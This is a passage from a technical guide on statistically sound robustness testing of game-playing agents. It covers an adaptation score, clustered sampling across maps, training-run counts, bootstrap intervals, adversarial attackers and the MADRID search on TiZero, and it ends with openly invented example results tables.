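$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{post}}}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})(1-Z_{\text{end}})}$$

$H_{\text{post}}$ is the length of the period after the change, and $T_{\text{rec}}$ is the time the agent takes to reach a chosen target. If the agent needs to recover but never reaches the target, $T_{\text{rec}}$ equals $H_{\text{post}}$. The recovery gain $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ is the rise from the agent's lowest point to its final value. The denominator lowers the score of agents that recover slowly.

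Suppose an agent averages 0.90 before the change. After the change, it averages 0.60, falls as low as 0.30, ends at 0.80 and never reaches the target of 0.90. Then $Z_{\text{final}}$ is 0.69, the numerator is 0.74, the denominator is 1.1 and the score is 0.67.

A second agent that averaged only 0.50 before the change but behaves identically after it scores 0.61. The first agent, which lost 30 points, therefore scores higher than the second, which gained 10. Wibowo and colleagues include earlier performance to separate consistently good agents from consistently poor ones, but this makes the score a bad measure of degradation. A deeper fall can also raise the score. If the first agent had sunk to 0.10 instead of 0.30, with the same average and final value, it would have scored 0.70.

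The result also depends on the target. In the grid-world experiment, every method had to reach a 90% success rate to count as recovered. PPO had averaged only 73% before the change, so it had to do much better than its earlier average.

The score leaves out the immediate effect of the change. Wibowo and colleagues report that separately, as the first result after the change minus the last one before it. Their differences were all between −0.020 and 0.004, but each success rate was a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode could change it by at most 0.02. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from these differences about how much the change hurt performance.

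A frozen agent can't learn, so any recovery gains in its adaptation score would come from random variation in its results. For such an agent, it is enough to report the score after the change and the size of the drop. The adaptation score might suit language-model agents that revise their notes between games, provided that the tester also reports the score's components.

### How many games, on how many maps

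If an agent wins half of its games, the standard error of its measured win rate over $n$ independent games is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/n}$. For 400 games, this is 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about ±5 points.

Games on the same map aren't independent, because a map that suits the agent tends to suit it every time. Suppose the tester plays $m$ games on each of $k$ maps, for $n = km$ games in all. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result and $\rho$ the correlation between two results from the same map. The sum of the results on one map has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, since each of the $m$ results also varies together with the other $m-1$. Adding up $k$ independent maps and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

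$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{k\,[\,m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\,]}{(km)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[\,1+(m-1)\rho\,]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of games by it gives the effective sample, the number of independent games that would be equally informative. The table shows four ways to play 400 games when $\rho = 0.2$.

| Maps × games on each | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% margin |
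|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 1.0 | 400 | ±5 points |
| 200 × 2 | 1.2 | 333 | ±5 points |
| 100 × 4 | 1.6 | 250 | ±6 points |
| 10 × 40 | 8.8 | 45 | ±15 points |

A correlation of 0.2 means that the agent's true win rate varies from map to map with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. More games on the same ten maps hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $10/0.2 = 50$. If maps take negligible effort to generate, the best plan is to play one game from each side on as many maps as possible.

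*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for estimating this effect from the results. Miller applied it to tests of language models, where several questions can share one passage of text. On DROP, a reading test, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

Even the ±15 is too small, because ten maps give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between maps. Replacing 1.96 with 2.26, the t-distribution value for ten maps, gives ±17. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on the normal approximation fail in small samples even when corrected for clustering, and recommends a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

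If the game will only ever have those ten maps, the correction is unnecessary and the margin for the agent's average on them is about ±4 points. The larger margins apply to claims about untested maps.

Both agents should play the same maps, because comparing their scores map by map gives a less noisy estimate of the difference between them than testing them on separate maps. If the two averages have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing the results halves the variance of the difference. Miller's worked example for this correlation gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half. With more than two agents, the tester can fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates one effect for each agent and one for each group of related games. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents such a model as a generalisation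 of Miller's method.

It takes more games to show which agent's score drops more after a change than to show which agent scores higher after it. Comparing the agents after the change involves two scores. If each score has an independent margin of error of ±5, the margin for their difference is about ±7. Comparing the drops involves four scores, before and after for both agents, so the margin is ±10. A test can therefore include enough games to show which agent is better after the change but too few to show which degraded more.

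Comparing the agents in many conditions also produces false alarms. If two agents are equally good, the chance that at least one of eight independent comparisons gives a 95% interval for their difference that wrongly excludes zero is 34%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which uses 99.4% intervals for eight comparisons.

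### Training runs

A script is the same program each time someone installs it, but training the same network twice produces two different players. Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the studio will release one particular frozen network, it only needs enough games with that network. If it wants to know whether its training method produces better players than the script, each training run counts as one observation. (By the same reasoning, a claim about scripts in general would need scripts by several authors.)

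If win rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average win rate over five runs has a 95% margin of error of about ±12 points. Playing more games with each network does not reduce this margin.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 training runs per method on eight tasks to measure how this margin shrinks as runs are added. The margin was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

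To plan the number of runs, a tester can use

$$\text{runs per method} = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference to detect and $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation between runs. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works this out for a standard deviation of 5 points. A difference of 5 points needs 16 runs per method, 3 points needs 44 and 2 points needs 99.

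Agarwal and colleagues (2021) argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that most published comparisons ignored the uncertainty of having few training runs. They recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, uses nine runs, drops the two best and the two worst, and averages the middle five.

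They also recommended bootstrap intervals. The tester draws a new sample of the same size from the results, allowing repeats, calculates its average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. In a stratified bootstrap, the tester draws separately within each game, so every game keeps its number of runs. When results are clustered by map, the tester must draw whole maps instead of single matches.

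A bootstrap can't make up for too few runs. With three runs, the chance that a resample contains only the lowest result is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the 95% interval for the mean stretches from the lowest result to the highest. That interval misses the true mean whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which for a symmetric distribution happens 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

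Interquartile means and stratified bootstrap intervals are now common. Delfosse and colleagues reported both in their study of altered Atari games. The number of runs still varies widely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* began with three runs and added more, while *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 runs for each method and paired them by random seed.

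The interquartile mean describes typical performance, so it can hide the failures a robustness test should find. In the invented results of the factorial test, the studio's learned agent has an interquartile mean of 73% over the eight conditions, compared with 60% for the script, because the calculation discards both conditions in which the learned agent did badly.

### Why random testing misses failures

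Suppose an agent loses every game on one map in a hundred. This lowers its average win rate by at most one percentage point, and a test on 100 random maps has a 37% chance of including no such map. The flaw may be tolerable if maps are always random, but players who can choose the map can pick a losing one for the agent every time. Opponents can also exploit a rare position if they can create it on purpose, like the ring of stones that beats KataGo.

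To look for the worst case against opponents, the tester can train an attacker against the frozen agent, as researchers did with KataGo. If $u(\pi,\mu)$ is the agent's win rate with policy $\pi$ against opponent $\mu$, then any trained attacker $\hat{\mu}$ gives an upper limit on the worst case:

$$\min_{\mu} u(\pi,\mu) \;\le\; u(\pi,\hat{\mu})$$

An agent that wins 30% of its games against the attacker would win at most 30% against a true best response, and possibly far fewer. Because an attacker's training can also stall, the tester should train several attackers, some from scratch and some from copies of strong players. The tester should take the attacker's final score from new games, because the version with the best training record was probably also lucky.

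Adding tree search can strengthen the attacker. ISMCTS-BR, a 2022 method, combines deep reinforcement learning with tree search to learn a best response to a given agent. The tree search takes a lot of compute, and a trained attacker usually finds one way to win and repeats it. Searching over maps and starting positions can produce a broader list of weaknesses.

### MADRID, step by step

Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced such a search, called MADRID, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* and tried it on TiZero. TiZero is a learned agent for Google Research Football, a simulated 11-a-side game, and had trained for 45 days on a large distributed system. It controls a team's ten outfield players, and the game controls the goalkeepers.

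The search looks for starting positions from which some other player does better than TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 of these reference players: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the game's three scripted bots, set to easy, medium and hard. The search then works as follows:

1. It divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and keeps a separate set of cells for each reference player. It places randomly generated positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players in some of the cells.
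2. It picks a stored position and moves the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. From this new position, the reference player plays against TiZero, and TiZero plays against itself. A goal for the side under test counts as 1 and a goal against it as −1. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps.
4. The search repeats these games four times and calculates the estimated regret, which is the reference player's average result minus TiZero's: $V(\pi_R,\pi_T) - V(\pi_T,\pi_T)$.
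5. It looks up the cell for the ball's new location. If the cell is empty or holds a position with lower regret, the new position goes in.

The search repeats steps 2 to 5 for 5,000 iterations. If a reference player scores in three of its four games from some position and neither side scores when TiZero plays itself, the regret is 0.75. The cells keep the results varied because a very bad position near one goal can't replace a moderately bad one in midfield.

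TiZero did slightly better than the reference players from random positions. But when play started from positions MADRID found, the reference players scored against TiZero about 70% of the time within the 128 steps (a full match lasts 3,000). A simpler search, which used the same cells but generated every position from scratch, did about as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind because it couldn't build on positions it had already found.

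In the recordings, TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, and three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them and scored. The scripted bots passed to better-placed teammates where TiZero took a poor shot. They most often gained an advantage when TiZero hesitated in front of the goal, where they would have shot at once. So a script that is weaker overall can still play better in particular positions and help to find a learned agent's faults.

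The 70% doesn't estimate how often TiZero fails in real matches. The search places players anywhere on the pitch, including in arrangements that may never occur in a match. It also keeps the highest of many noisy estimates, each based on only four repetitions, so some of the stored positions probably scored high by chance. A tester should replay each position about 100 times and check whether similar positions occur in recorded matches. Starting the search from recorded positions and making small changes would help keep the arrangements realistic.

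MADRID can also miss faults. If none of the 51 reference players handles a position better than TiZero, the regret is zero or less, even if a good human would score easily. The search is slow, and in this study a run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one GPU.

The studio could use the same method on its maps by sorting them into cells by size and number of passes, then making small changes to the walls. MAESTRO, a training method from 2023, chooses maps and opponents together. A test could do the same, because some failures may occur only when an unusual map is combined with an unusual opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 thesis, repeats the findings on TiZero and applies this kind of search to a different class of systems.

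### Searching a script just as hard

Samvelyan and colleagues used MADRID to search for weaknesses in TiZero, a learned agent, but used the scripted bots only as reference players. Their study therefore can't show whether the bots have fewer weaknesses than TiZero. MADRID needs only its target's moves, so it would work on a scripted bot too.

For a fair comparison, both agents should face the same number of search games, the same number of separately trained attackers and the same range of maps. The tester should count games instead of hours, because a fast script plays more games in an hour. Both agents should also have the same reference players. In the TiZero study, 48 of the 51 reference players were earlier versions of the target, so using that set to test a script would not give an equivalent comparison.

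The attacker should also have equal access to both agents. If it may query the network to predict the learned agent's next move, it should be able to run the script to predict the scripted agent's next move. The tester should report flaws found by reading the script too, but list them separately and record the hours spent reading.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Even with random testing, a result that occurs in none of 50 training runs in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* has a 95% interval of 0% to 7.1% for its true rate. A directed search doesn't support such an interval, because its positions aren't a random sample. It may also have found nothing because it covered the wrong positions or because the attacker was poorly trained.

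A tester can check the search by planting a fault. For example, the tester can make a copy of the script that never defends its northern entrance, and give a copy of the learned agent a small rule that overrides its moves so that it makes the same mistake. If the search misses the fault in both copies, its failure to find faults in the originals is very weak evidence that they have none. Finding the fault shows only that the search can detect faults of that kind.

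### A results table to copy

The tables below use the studio's invented win rates. Each agent played four games on each of 100 maps per condition, with a correlation of 0.2 between games on the same map. The margins are 95% intervals, and those in the last two columns assume a correlation of 0.4 between the agents' scores. The "extra drop" is the learned agent's drop minus the script's, with the conditions treated as independent.

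| Condition | Learned agent | Script | Learned agent's lead | Learned agent's extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 80% ± 5 | 65% ± 6 | +15 ± 6 | – |
| Longer match | 77% ± 5 | 63% ± 6 | +14 ± 6 | 1 ± 9 |
| New map | 76% ± 5 | 62% ± 6 | +14 ± 6 | 1 ± 9 |
| New opponent | 74% ± 5 | 60% ± 6 | +14 ± 6 | 1 ± 9 |
| Longer match, new map | 48% ± 6 | 60% ± 6 | −12 ± 7 | 27 ± 9 |
| Longer match, new opponent | 71% ± 6 | 58% ± 6 | +13 ± 6 | 2 ± 9 |
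| New map, new opponent | 70% ± 6 | 57% ± 6 | +13 ± 6 | 2 ± 9 |
| All three | 42% ± 6 | 55% ± 6 | −13 ± 7 | 28 ± 9 |

The lead shows which agent performs better after each change, and the extra drop shows which agent's performance fell more. In five of the changed conditions, the learned agent is clearly ahead, but the test doesn't show which agent's performance fell more.

A second table holds what the averages leave out. These figures are also invented.

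| Measure | Learned agent | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Worst condition, replayed on 100 new maps | 44% ± 6 | 54% ± 6 |
| Not yet defeated after 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 steps (longer match, new map) | 93%, 66%, 50% | 85%, 70%, 62% |
| Nine further training runs (longer match, new map) | Interquartile mean 46%, lowest 19% | Not applicable |
| Lowest win rate against three trained attackers, 20 million steps each | 12% | 3% |
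| Positions found in 20,000 search games | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, positions lost in at least 80 of 100 replays | 14 | 22 |
| Planted fault found by the same search | Yes | Yes |
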